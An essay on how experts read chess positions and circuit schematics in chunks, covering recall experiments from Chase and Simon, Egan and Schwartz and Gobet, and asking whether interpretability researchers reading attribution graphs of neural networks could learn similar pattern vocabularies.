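# How experts read circuit diagrams in chunks, and whether interpretability researchers could do the same

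## Circuit diagrams, chunks and graphs of a neural network

A circuit diagram, or schematic, shows the components of an electronic circuit as standard symbols and the wires that join them as lines. Experienced technicians read schematics much better than beginners. Psychologists have studied this skill since the 1970s. Their main explanation, which comes from research on chess, is that experts see familiar groups of parts, called chunks, while beginners see the parts one at a time. This explanation now also matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. They draw graphs of a network's computation, and these graphs often have hundreds of nodes and take a long time to read.

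### A small power supply

Most electronic equipment contains a power supply, a circuit that turns the alternating current (AC) from a wall socket into steady direct current (DC). A simple one needs nine components. A transformer takes in the current from the socket and changes its voltage. Four diodes, which let current through in one direction only, turn the alternating current into pulses that all flow the same way. A large capacitor stores charge during each pulse and releases it between pulses. A transistor, a resistor and a Zener diode, a special type of diode that holds a nearly fixed voltage, keep the output level when the input or the load changes. The nine components form four sections: a source (here the transformer), a rectifier (the four ordinary diodes), a filter (the capacitor) and a regulator (the other three components).

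*TC 9-62* (2005), a US Army training circular, gives example voltages for each section of a power supply. The transformer receives 115 volts AC and triples it to 345. The rectifier turns that into about 173 volts of pulsating DC, the filter smooths the pulses to 110 volts with some ripple, and the regulator holds the output at a constant 110. A reader can follow all of this without thinking about any single diode, because each section is treated as a black box, a subcircuit known only by its input and output. Technicians also need to know how the sections work inside. *Solid-State Power Supplies*, a chapter of a US Navy course, teaches trainees to describe the supply both as a whole unit and section by section, and to narrow a fault down to one area.

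The same components and connections can be arranged on the page in many ways. By convention, the main signal runs from left to right, with positive supply lines near the top and ground near the bottom, and whoever draws the schematic usually keeps the parts of a section close together. This kind of layout is secondary notation, meaning that it carries meaning for the reader although the formal notation does not require it. A netlist, which lists only the components and the points each one connects to, describes the same circuit without the layout.

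A chunk is a group of elements that a person has learned to recognise and recall as one unit. There is more than one way to chunk the power supply's nine components. A reader who groups them by kind would put the Zener diode with the four diodes of the rectifier, but one who groups them by job would put it with the transistor and the resistor, which look nothing like it. These three parts form the regulator. It is a functional chunk, which means a group of parts that together do one job and are often unlike one another.

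### What chess players remember

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what separates chess masters from weaker players. He found that masters remembered positions much better. After looking at a position from a real game for about five seconds, a master could put back around 91% of the pieces, and a weak player around 41%. The two groups hardly differed in how deeply they searched or how many moves they considered.

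Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner, and added a way to find the boundaries between chunks. On middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master correctly placed about 16 at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. A generally better memory would have helped on both kinds of board, so the master's advantage had to come from knowing what real positions look like.

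To find the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gap between placing one piece and the next. In a second task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, glancing back at it whenever they liked. Chase and Simon assumed that the players took in one chunk per glance. Players seldom left more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated pieces placed less than two seconds apart in the recall task as part of one chunk, and a longer pause as a boundary between chunks.

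They checked whether this line was arbitrary. For each pair of pieces placed consecutively, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two were on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pairs with a short gap had many such relations, while pairs separated by a long pause had about as many as two pieces picked at random. Across the sixteen combinations of relations, the frequencies for short gaps in recall correlated at 0.89 with those for single glances in copying, and at −0.03 with the frequencies expected by chance. For long pauses, the correlation with chance was 0.87.

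The master's chunks were also rather stereotyped. Of 77 chunks from 14 positions, 60 were chains of pawns, the usual defensive formations around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of one colour. Chase and Simon concluded that a modest number of variants on about half a dozen types of configuration would account for what their master recognised.

They explain that this gets around the limits of memory because short-term memory, the small store that holds what a person has in mind at the moment, keeps only a label for each chunk. The label is enough to retrieve the chunk's contents from long-term memory, where years of play have put them. A master can therefore hold a castled king with its pawns in the same place that a beginner uses for a single pawn.

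### How many chunks, and how large

If that is right, players of every strength should recall about the same number of chunks, and stronger players should recall larger ones. Chase and Simon found that stronger players did recall larger chunks, but the number of chunks also varied. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, and the master recalled 7.7 chunks per position against the beginner's 5.3.

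Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, attributed much of the difficulty in measuring chunks to the limited capacity of the hand. A chess player can hold only four or five physical pieces at once, so they place a large chunk in several handfuls, and the pauses between handfuls look like chunk boundaries. Gobet and Clarkson had four masters, four club players and four novices reconstruct positions both on a physical board and on a computer screen, where they placed each piece with a mouse. Accuracy was the same in both conditions. On the screen, the largest chunks averaged nearly 15 pieces for masters, 9.0 for club players and 6.3 for novices, and players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks. On the physical board, the masters' largest chunks averaged only 7.5 pieces, and they recalled 4.5 chunks.

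Estimates of short-term memory capacity had already fallen from the seven or so chunks George Miller proposed in 1956 to the three or four that later researchers argued for. Gobet and Clarkson's figure of three or fewer is at the low end and comes from only twelve people, but it is hard to dismiss because they compared the same players on a screen and a board. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998), a larger replication, had also supported the two-second boundary on which the figure depends.

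Chunks of 15 pieces are too big for the original account, and Gobet and Simon had proposed template theory to deal with such findings. In this theory, when a player meets a chunk often, it grows into a template, a larger structure with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary between positions. A player can fill the slots within seconds, so one template may cover much of a board, and visual short-term memory needs to hold only three items. Electronics research has a related notion, the schema, which is a learned description of a standard subcircuit's structure and behaviour.

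Two later findings modify the 1973 account. First, masters keep a small advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon (2000), in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, attribute this to masters knowing so many chunks that a few will appear on a random board by chance. In Gobet and Clarkson's data, masters recalled 70% of the pieces on real boards and novices 17%. On random boards they recalled 22% and 14%, a gap too small to be statistically reliable with so few players. Second, familiar patterns help recall early in training. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, describes an experiment by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues on 51 students with between six months and two years of basic training. The students also recalled real positions better than random ones. Their recall of real positions accounted for 35% of the variation in their playing strength,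 measured by ten chess puzzles, which was more than any test of planning or general working memory did. This correlation doesn't show that memorising patterns made anyone play better.

Gobet and Clarkson also found a possible problem with identifying chunks by simply asking people. They gave the players printed positions and a pencil and told them to circle the pieces that belonged together. The circled groups averaged 3.9 pieces on real positions, while the chunks from the copying task averaged 9.8. Masters' groups were no larger than novices'. The players were tired by then and some had lost interest, so the test was not clean, but the result is still a reason to treat circled groups and timed pauses as separate kinds of evidence.

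### Features and attribution graphs

In the diagrams that interpretability researchers read, features take the place of a schematic's components. A feature is a direction or unit inside a neural network that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as the word "digital". Some researchers use the network's own neurons as their units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argued that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so they trained a second network to reproduce the output of certain layers of the first, with only a few of the second network's units active at a time. Those units are their features.

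An attribution graph shows the features that are active on one prompt, with edges for how much each contributes to other features and to the output. It also has nodes for the tokens of the prompt (words or pieces of words) and for the error, meaning whatever the features failed to capture. The weight of the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is how strongly *s* is active on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the strength of the connection between the two. The edges into *t* add up to its total input, and *t* becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

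Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a small language model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and these feed others that promote "DAG" as a whole. Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with a D, and the researchers merged the three features into one labelled group, which they call a supernode.

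That simple description is what remained after people had worked on the graph. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The later graphs in *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies similar methods to a model that generates images, are no smaller. After pruning, they have a median of 310 nodes for features in the image part of the model and 493 for features in the text part. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that much work remains even after researchers have found and verified the circuit behind a behaviour, because people still cannot read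 it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this work can take one to two hours for a single graph.

Size is only part of the difficulty. The symbol for a capacitor means the same thing in every schematic, but Ameisen and colleagues' second networks contain between 300,000 and 30 million features, and a person or program has to work out what each active one responds to. A schematic also shows every connection in the circuit, while an attribution graph covers only one prompt. The original method also leaves out how the network decides which earlier words to draw information from. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to fill that gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the software's public release, says only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal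 the steps behind an output.

### Would a vocabulary of patterns help?

Three chunks of 15 pieces make 45 pieces, more than a chess set contains. Patel and colleagues' most heavily pruned graphs have 40 to 80 features, so as a rough estimate, a reader whose chunks were as large as a chess master's might take in one of the smaller graphs at a glance. Their denser graphs have around 585 features, so each of the three chunks would have to cover nearly 200.

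The comparison is crude. It overstates the difficulty of reading a graph because the graph stays on the screen, so a reader can go through it one region at a time without holding all of it in mind. But it also misses a difficulty, since a chess player can see which pieces attack which from their positions, while a graph's edges are extra information to read.

In experiments at Bell Laboratories in 1979, skilled technicians recalled schematics in functional chunks. Engineers deliberately build circuits out of standard subcircuits, so a technician who learns to recognise a rectifier in one power supply will find one in the next. Nobody designed the inside of a language model that way, so this advantage may not carry over. For a learned vocabulary to let a reader handle a larger graph, networks would have to contain motifs, which are small patterns of connected parts that recur in many graphs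 and do a similar job in each. People would also have to be able to learn these motifs, and recognising them would have to help with tasks such as explaining an output or finding what went wrong. Those tasks demand much more than reconstructing a chess position after seeing it for five seconds.

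## Recall of circuit drawings: the Bell Laboratories experiments of 1979

Most research on the nature of chunks has used chess, as Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) note in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*. At Bell Laboratories, Egan and Schwartz (1979) instead ran three experiments on people who read schematics, reported in *Chunking in Recall of Symbolic Drawings*. Schematics are a harder test of the idea of chunks because only someone who knows what a regulator does has much reason to remember its three parts together, whereas a chess player could pick out many of the master's pawn chains and castled kings by eye without understanding the position.

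### One technician and 36 drawings

The first experiment had a single participant, a technician with more than 25 years' experience. Egan and Schwartz asked the technician to circle the groups of symbols in schematics that performed a function together. Three months later, the technician studied 36 drawings for 10 seconds each and rebuilt each one from memory. By then the technician probably didn't remember the circles, so Egan and Schwartz could use them to predict which symbols the technician would recall together.

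The technician correctly recalled an average of 10.4 symbols per drawing, or 58% of the about 18 symbols in a typical drawing. To find the chunks, Egan and Schwartz compared the order of recall with the circled groups. They counted an unbroken run of symbols from one group as a chunk.

The technician took an average of 5.0 seconds to go from one symbol to the next within a chunk, and 5.8 seconds to go from one chunk to another. The error rate was .11 for symbols that continued a chunk and .21 for symbols that began a new one. The chunks became smaller as recall went on, from 3.19 symbols to 1.82. The early ones were not much smaller than the first chunks of Chase and Simon's chess master.

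The error rates are better evidence for chunks than the times. The technician averaged 5.0 seconds even inside a group, so Chase and Simon's two-second rule would have put most symbols in chunks of their own. The technician probably spent much of that time rebuilding the drawing, and a difference of 0.8 seconds is small by comparison.

The same technician set the boundaries and recalled the drawings, so strictly the experiment shows only that this person's recall matched their own idea of what the parts did. Gobet and Clarkson found less agreement in their chess players, who circled groups far smaller than their chunks. Perhaps "which parts do a job together?" is a clearer question about a circuit than "which pieces belong together?" is about a chess position.

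### Technicians and novices

The second experiment compared six technicians with six novices. Each recalled meaningful drawings, recalled random drawings in which the symbols no longer formed a working circuit, and did a guessing task. The technicians recalled more of the meaningful drawings than the novices did, but had no reliable advantage on the random ones.

The technicians' advantage depended on how the symbols fitted together. As with random chess boards, this result is evidence against a generally better memory, and it is also evidence against familiarity with the symbols alone. A technician immediately recognizes a triangle against a bar as a diode, while a novice may have to remember the two shapes, but this should help the technician just as much when the diode is in a senseless place.

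*Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) lists the electronics result with similar ones from the board games Go and Othello, bridge, computer programming and basketball. In all of these, experts recalled real material much better than others did, but they lost most or all of that advantage when the researchers scrambled the material.

### Function or closeness?

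The layout of the drawings could explain the technicians' chunks more simply. The parts of a section are usually drawn close together, so someone who knew no electronics could work from left to right, recall the four diodes of a rectifier one after another, and be scored as having recalled a functional chunk.

Egan and Schwartz tested this by scoring the same recall a second time with bogus groups, which were sets of neighboring symbols that did not form a functional unit. If closeness produces the chunks, the bogus groups should yield chunks about as large as those from the real groups.

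For example, suppose the nine parts of the power supply stand in a row: transformer, four diodes, capacitor, transistor, resistor, Zener diode. The functional groups have one, four, one and three parts. Bogus groups of the same sizes might be the transformer with the first two diodes; the third diode alone; the fourth diode with the capacitor, transistor and resistor; and the Zener diode alone.

A person who recalls the row from left to right produces four runs under either scoring, with an average of 2.25 symbols per run. A person who recalls the regulator first, then the rectifier, the capacitor and the transformer also produces four runs under the functional scoring, but six under the bogus scoring, which lowers the average to 1.5.

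Luck also matters, because someone who recalled the nine parts in random order would sometimes name two from the same group in succession. On average, they would produce about seven runs of 1.3 symbols. Some of the chunk sizes that Egan and Schwartz report aren't much larger, so the raw size of a chunk means little without a comparison. Bogus groups of the same sizes as the real ones provide that comparison, because luck helps both scorings equally.

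The rescoring showed that the technicians' larger chunks depended on function and that closeness on the page could not explain them. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who hopes to apply it to other kinds of diagram, because it means the technicians were not merely relying on a helpful layout.

It doesn't separate function from other factors such as wiring, though. Parts that work together are nearly always wired together, so a technician who followed the wires would recall many functional groups without thinking about what they were for. It also doesn't account for guessing. A technician who recognised a rectifier and filled in four diodes from general knowledge would produce a perfect functional chunk of four.

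### The guessing objection

Suppose a technician glances at a drawing, recognizes it as a power supply, and remembers almost nothing else. The technician can still put a transformer at the left, diodes next to it and a large capacitor after those, and most of this will be right. A novice can't do that, and neither can the technician when the drawing is random. Guessing would therefore give the technician a large advantage on meaningful drawings and none on random ones, just as a superior memory for real circuits would.

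How much this matters depends on how well technicians guess. Let *n* be the number of symbols in a drawing, *m* the number that the technician really remembers, and *g* the chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The expected score is

*s* = *m* + *g*(*n* − *m*), which gives *m* = (*s* − *gn*) / (1 − *g*).

For the technician in the first experiment, *s* was 10.4 and *n* about 18. If *g* was 0.25, the technician actually remembered about eight symbols, and if it was 0.5, fewer than three. These values of *g* are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the technician tries to fill every gap and that forgotten symbols are as easy to guess as any others. But schematics use few kinds of symbol, and engineers combine them in standard ways, so a high value of *g* is not absurd.

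Egan and Schwartz included the guessing task in their second experiment because of this problem, but they could not rule guessing out.

Chess researchers have answered the same objection more successfully. Gobet and Simon reasoned that if masters guessed more often than other players, they should also put more pieces on wrong squares. On random boards shown for five seconds, masters misplaced an average of 1.0 pieces, and two groups of weaker players misplaced 3.1 and 3.4. In another of their experiments, masters averaged 2.4 and the weaker groups 5.5 and 3.9. None of these differences was statistically significant, but masters showed no sign of guessing more. According to Gobet's *Expert Memory* (1998), De Groot and his colleagues also found that masters' advantage doesn't come from a general knowledge of where pieces tend to stand.

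Gobet and Simon's error counts don't settle whether technicians guess parts of the circuits they draw. The counts come from random boards, where a player has little to base a guess on. Technicians may be guessing on real circuits, where correct guesses produce no errors to count. Also, general knowledge of where chess pieces stand would be like knowing that capacitors are common, which is much less than knowing what must follow a rectifier.

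The error rates from the first experiment don't distinguish between these two explanations either. The rate within chunks should be low whether the technician remembered each group as a unit or remembered one part of it and correctly inferred the rest.

A better test would use circuits with a deliberate oddity, such as a power supply with a resistor where the filter capacitor should be. A technician who guessed would draw a capacitor, while one who remembered the drawing would draw the resistor, and might well remember it better than any other part.

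The answer matters for attribution graphs too, because language models aren't built from standard parts. A researcher who fills in the steps they expect to find in a graph therefore has less reason than a technician to expect to be right. They could appear to be reading the graph expertly when they are applying their own theory of how the model should work.

### Naming the circuit first

Egan and Schwartz proposed that skilled technicians do more than recognise one familiar cluster after another. In their account, a technician first identifies what kind of circuit the whole drawing shows, then generates the parts that such a circuit should have and checks each against what they remember of the drawing.

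A technician might reconstruct a power supply from memory as follows. A transformer and some diodes suggest that the circuit is a power supply. A power supply needs a rectifier, and a common type has four diodes. The technician recalls seeing four, so draws them in. Next there should be a filter, which could be a single capacitor or a capacitor with a coil. The technician does not remember a coil, so draws only the capacitor. The regulator comes last, and here the technician may remember only that there was a transistor.

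On this account, the technician's skill consists of guessing parts from general knowledge and keeping only those that agree with some memory of the page, a check that plain guessing leaves out. This helps to explain why Egan and Schwartz found guessing so hard to exclude, since an expert with a faint memory of the drawing and an expert with none would often write down the same parts.

The rival theory is perceptual chunking, which Chase and Simon developed for chess. In Gobet's description, a player notices simple features of the position, and a series of tests on these features, each taking about 10 milliseconds, leads to a matching pattern in long-term memory. An expert has between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns, and learning a new one takes about eight seconds. The process doesn't require the player to know what the position as a whole is about.

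The two accounts differ on the effect of longer study time, which the third experiment tested. As study time increased, the average chunk grew from 1.9 to 2.2 symbols, while the number of chunks stayed the same.

Perceptual chunking in its original form does not easily explain this result. The patterns in long-term memory already have a certain size before the technician sees the drawing, so extra time should mostly help the technician find more of them, at least until short-term memory is full. The result makes more sense if the technician names the circuit first. The name provides a list of functional groups, which stays the same however long the technician looks, and further study fills in the parts of each group. The result also counts against pure guessing. Once a technician knows that the circuit is a power supply, more study should not improve guesses based on the name alone.

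But an increase of 0.3 symbols is small and could have other explanations. If people can learn a new chunk in about eight seconds, some may have enlarged old chunks during the longer study periods. The slots in the later template theory also allow chunks to grow. The third experiment is therefore more of a problem for the chunking theory of 1973 than for chunking in general.

The number of chunks in the first experiment also fits the idea that the technician named the circuit. If his chunks had between 1.82 and 3.19 symbols, the 10.4 symbols he recalled make between three and six chunks. That was well within the limit of about seven accepted in 1979, but it is above the three or fewer that Gobet and Clarkson later found on a computer screen. The small capacity of the hand can't explain the excess when circled groups define the chunks. The technician can exceed this lower limit if the circuit's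 name takes one place in short-term memory and helps him recall the rest. The count is rough, though, because leaving a group and coming back to it later would have added a chunk without his remembering anything more.

Later writers have not always noticed that Egan and Schwartz had doubts. Lane, Cheng and Gobet, in *Problem Solving with Diagrams*, cite them next to Chase and Simon as a source for "the perceptual chunking theory". Egan and Schwartz's data support the claim that technicians recall functional groups, but give less support to the claim that they find those groups by matching visual patterns.

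### Evidence for conceptual knowledge in chess

Researchers have had a similar argument about chess players for decades, and some of the evidence favours Egan and Schwartz. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* gives the example of a "bad bishop", a bishop stuck behind pawns with no room to move. Positions with a bad bishop can look different from one another, so no single pattern of pieces on squares covers them all. A player who knows the concept can still use it to understand even an unfamiliar position. "Rectifier" is a similar concept. Rectifiers can have one, two or four diodes, and a technician calls them all by the same name because of what they do.

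Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, gave 79 players a memory test and a test of chess knowledge. The two scores correlated at .67. Players who know more have usually also played more, and so have seen more patterns. Lane and Chang therefore controlled for time spent on study and casual play and for the number of tournament games played. Knowledge still explained 16% of the variation in memory. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, explained another 13%.

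They concluded that both concepts and familiar patterns matter. The 16% may overestimate what concepts contribute, because hours and games are imperfect measures of how many patterns a player has learned. Two players with the same hours and games can have learned very different numbers of patterns, and the one who learned more probably also learned more facts.

An experiment can get around this by giving people the concept directly. In *Role of High-Level Knowledge in Memory for Chess Positions*, Cooke, Atlas and colleagues (1993) showed experienced players a position and gave them a verbal description of it either before or after. A description given first can change how the player takes in the position, while one given afterwards can only help the player reconstruct it. If knowing the whole helps people see the parts, recall should be better when the description comes first.

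The same design would suit schematics well. An experimenter could say "this is a regulated power supply" before the drawing appeared or after it had gone. A technician who merely guessed from the name would do equally well in both cases, since the name is available by the time of recall, but one who used it to guide their study of the drawing would do better hearing it first. If the name made no difference, technicians might not be using it, or they might identify the circuit too quickly to need it. Using unusual or badly drawn circuits would make the second possibility less likely.

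The two accounts suggest teaching interpretability researchers different things. If experts work mainly from familiar clusters, a researcher could start by learning to spot a list of small motifs. If experts name the whole first, such a list would be less useful without names for whole computations, comparable to "power supply" or "amplifier", to guide the search for motifs. A reader of attribution graphs already gets some idea of the whole from the prompt and the model's answer. These show what the model did, but it could often have done it in several ways.

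### What the random drawings can tell us

The two accounts also predict different results for random drawings. A technician who depends on naming the whole circuit should have no advantage, because a random drawing isn't any kind of circuit. A technician who knows many small patterns should have a slight advantage, because a few familiar groups will turn up by accident, as on a random chess board. Egan and Schwartz found no advantage, which seems to favour naming.

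With six people in each group, however, they could easily have missed a small effect. This happened often in chess research. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for three to 10 seconds. The strongest players did better than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's famous study, which had three players. If skill made no difference, the chance of a result this lopsided would be only about 0.2%. Yet Gobet and Simon mark the difference as statistically significant in just two of the 13, so someone reading the experiments one at a time would have seen mostly failures to find an effect.

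In chess, skill also has only a small effect on recall of random positions. A difference of 400 points in Elo, the numerical rating of players, is a large difference in strength. It went with about five more pieces recalled from real positions, but only about one more from random ones. Gobet and Simon asked whether studies in other fields, which had also used small groups, found no effect because there was none or because they lacked statistical power.

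Twenty years later, Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, tried to answer this with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covered 45 studies with 55 separate samples, and experts did better than novices on random material in 49 of the samples. Sala and Gobet could calculate the correlation between expertise and recall for 28 samples, with 903 people in all. It averaged .41, with a 95% confidence interval from .29 to .51.

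That figure is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish weak results from small studies. When Sala and Gobet corrected for this, the correlation fell to .29 but was still clearly above zero, with an interval from .17 to .41.

In an experiment with six people in each of two groups, a correlation between expertise and recall has to reach about .58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Such an experiment would detect a true correlation of .41 only about three times in ten, and one of .29 about one time in six. Egan and Schwartz were therefore likely to find no significant advantage whether or not technicians have a small one.

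Whether the average applies to electronics is less certain, because the correlation varied between fields:

| Field | Samples | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 | .69 | .35 to .86 |
| Games | 11 | .42 | .25 to .56 |
| Programming | 6 | .36 | .21 to .49 |
| Sports | 3 | .30 | −.04 to .58 |
| Other | 3 | .24 | −.09 to .52 |

Electronics would belong in the last row, where the result was not significant. Sala and Gobet counted Egan and Schwartz's study among their 55 samples but left it out of the correlations, which they calculated only from studies that reported enough data. The three samples in the row are taxi drivers who heard street names, people who read sequences of chemical symbols, and participants in a doctoral study of database design who saw diagrams with shuffled labels. Only the database diagrams have much in common with a schematic,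 and participants had three minutes to study each one.

Sala and Gobet attribute the very high figure for music to material that was not very random. In some of the music experiments, people had to recall just five notes, each in one of nine positions, so familiar sequences must have come up often. Familiar patterns are much less likely to arise by chance in a chess position, which has 20 or more pieces on 64 squares. Schematics may be closer to music because they use few kinds of symbol. If an experimenter shuffles 18 symbols, there is a good chance that a resistor will land next to a capacitor, a pair that forms a simple filter in many real circuits. If technicians have small visual patterns in memory, they should therefore recognize some of them even in random drawings.

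Sala and Gobet take their result as evidence against theories that explain expert memory by high-level knowledge alone. Experts might also have better working memory, the ability to hold and use information over short periods. Sala and Gobet think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the experts in many of the studies were older than the novices and working memory declines with age.

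If the result holds for technicians as well, they must do more than name the circuit. They almost certainly do in any case, because something in a drawing has to suggest a power supply before a technician can identify one. A small familiar group, such as a transformer next to four diodes, would be enough. The technician could then use the name to look for the filter and the regulator. In that case, perceptual chunks would start the process and conceptual knowledge would direct the rest, which is close to Gobet's description of template theory as a combination of low-level patterns with knowledge of what kind of situation they belong to.

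## Finding and fixing faults with the diagram in view

Technicians seldom have to remember a schematic, because it lies open on the bench while they work. If they forget whether a filter has a coil in it, they can look. Recall experiments therefore don't show what chunks contribute to finding and fixing faults.

In *An Analysis of First Impression in the Reading of Electrical Schematic Diagrams*, Burroughs, Hoag and Dorris (1980) compared how technicians drew schematics from memory and how they drew them when they could check the original. Fifteen US Air Force technicians redrew ten schematics of between 11 and 31 elements. In the memory task, they saw each schematic for 12 seconds. In the other task, they could open a folder containing the schematic as often as they liked, but could never see the original and their copy together. The first element a technician drew came as part of a chunk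 in 127 of the 150 drawings from memory and 107 of the 150 made with the folder.

So the technicians kept chunking when they could have copied one element at a time, but they did it less. Burroughs and colleagues explain that someone who can look again doesn't need to take in much per glance. The comparison is somewhat imprecise, because the researchers identified chunks by glances in the folder task and by the timing or clustering of recall in the memory task. They also don't break the results down by skill, although their sample had five technicians at each of three Air Force skill ratings.

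The task hardly affected where the technicians began. In all ten schematics, the most popular first element was the same for both tasks. More than three quarters of the first elements came from the top left quarter of the page, which held only about a fifth of all the elements. The technicians may have been following the signal, since inputs are usually on the left, or they may have started at the top left because that is where people who read English start a page.

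### Where to put the meter

Groups of parts can also help in a way that has little to do with memory. Suppose the nine-part power supply has no output. A standard strategy is to run a test that splits the suspect parts in half, and repeat until only one is left. But a meter can't test just any half. For example, no single reading would show whether the fault is among two of the diodes, the capacitor and the Zener diode.

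A technician who sees the circuit as four sections knows where a reading will be useful. By the Army circular's figures, there should be about 110 volts DC, with some ripple, at the point between the filter and the regulator. If there is, the fault is probably in the regulator. If there is no voltage, the technician next measures the transformer's output, which should be 345 volts AC. If that reading is right, the rectifier or the filter has probably failed, and two readings have narrowed nine candidates to five.

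A technician who treated the sections only as black boxes could still misdiagnose a fault. For example, a short circuit in the regulator would also pull down the voltage at the filter, so the technician would look for a bad diode.

Geiselman, Samet and Wickens (1983), in *Mental Representation of Circuit Diagrams*, raised a related objection to theories that treat troubleshooting as a series of decisions about what to test next. A troubleshooter needs only a list of parts to halve the number of suspect parts, but the theories don't specify what belongs on the list or how the troubleshooter organises it. Geiselman and colleagues thought this was the real difference between experts and novices.

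### Knowing a circuit and working on it

The US Office of Naval Research funded Geiselman and colleagues' three-year programme in the hope of improving technicians' training. The researchers distinguished structural from procedural knowledge. In their scheme, structural knowledge covers both how a device is built and what its parts do, for example that a transformer changes an AC voltage. Procedural knowledge covers what a person can do with the device, such as finding out whether a capacitor is faulty or changing a power supply to filter its output better.

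They added a third kind, prototypical knowledge, which relates a circuit to a general type. A reader works up from the parts, replacing a group of them with a single item such as "rectifier", and then works down from the type of circuit to fill in whatever is still missing. Working down from the type closely resembles Egan and Schwartz's idea that technicians name the circuit first.

In the first year, technicians of varying skill reconstructed circuits from memory and divided them into groups of components. The more skilled and less skilled differed considerably in time and errors. But technicians at the same skill level varied so much in how they organised the circuits that the levels overlapped widely. Geiselman and colleagues give no figures for the overlap in their 1983 report, but they doubted that even a large sample would show much effect of skill on organisation.

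They attributed this to the conventional layout of the diagrams, which means technicians form much the same groups whether they go by position or by function. They expected a difference to appear in badly drawn diagrams, which an expert could mentally reorganise.

This seems to conflict with Egan and Schwartz's finding that closeness on the page could not explain their technicians' chunks, but the two teams asked different questions. Egan and Schwartz compared two ways of scoring the same recall, while Geiselman and colleagues compared people with one another. Technicians could all group by function and still differ greatly in skill. If so, people learn functional grouping fairly early, and after that it no longer distinguishes more skilled technicians from less skilled ones.

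Geiselman and colleagues concluded that they had been studying the less important kind of knowledge. They argued that drilling novices on circuit diagrams until they hardly made a mistake would not be enough to make them experts. So they spent the second year on tasks in which people had to do something to a circuit.

### Fix, alter and complete

The novices in the second year were 12 students from electronics trade schools in the Los Angeles area. The nine experts worked as technicians and had five years' experience on average, after two to four years of college. Geiselman and colleagues designed six circuits, three analogue and three digital, and set three tasks:

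- **Fix:** find and correct an error in the circuit, given the symptoms it causes.
- **Alter:** change what a working circuit does, for example the frequency of a tuning unit.
- **Complete:** fill in a blank where a whole functional unit is missing.

Everyone did each task twice in a single two-hour session, once with an analogue circuit and once with a digital one, thinking aloud throughout. One of the investigators then sorted the transcripts, called protocols, into four classes without knowing who was an expert. In a directed protocol, the person followed a plan with goals and if-then steps. A re-directed protocol was similar, but at some point the person recognised a wrong turn and changed direction. In an immediate protocol, the person gave a snap answer. In the fourth class, the person used trial and error ("maybe this, no, maybe that").

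The results for the three tasks were as follows, with times in minutes:

| Task and group | Workable solutions | Directed | Re-directed | Immediate | Trial and error | Initial study | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix, experts | .50 | .67 | .33 | .00 | .00 | 3.2 | 11.9 |
| Fix, novices | .20 | .60 | .30 | .10 | .00 | 3.3 | 13.8 |
| Alter, experts | 1.00 | .50 | .33 | .00 | .17 | 3.0 | 16.8 |
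| Alter, novices | .20 | .10 | .40 | .00 | .50 | 3.0 | 15.9 |
| Complete, experts | .75 | .50 | .17 | .17 | .17 | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| Complete, novices | .25 | .20 | .10 | .30 | .40 | 2.7 | 8.4 |

The experts solved far more problems than the novices, and Geiselman and colleagues report that this advantage was significant on every task. They emphasize the alter and complete tasks most, where the two groups also worked differently. Geiselman and colleagues write that 75% of the experts' protocols on these tasks were directed, but this matches their table only if the re-directed protocols are included. Counted the same way, the novices' figure is 40%.

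The results seem to come from fewer protocols than the design called for. Nine experts with six problems each should have produced 54 protocols, or 18 per task. But the experts' shares in the table are all multiples of one sixth and the novices' are all multiples of one tenth, as they would be if each task had only six expert protocols and ten novice ones. The success rates don't fit the full sample either, since no number of solutions out of 18 comes to 75%. The report doesn't give the counts. If there were six and ten per task, the experts used trial and error in two of 12 protocols on the alter and complete tasks combined, and the novices in nine of 20, a difference that could well be due to chance.

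The fix task is the closest to a technician's ordinary work, and it fits the authors' argument worst. Experts and novices went about it in much the same way. Both groups studied the circuit for a little over three minutes, nobody used trial and error, and the two groups had almost the same shares of directed and re-directed protocols. But the experts solved half the problems and the novices solved a fifth.

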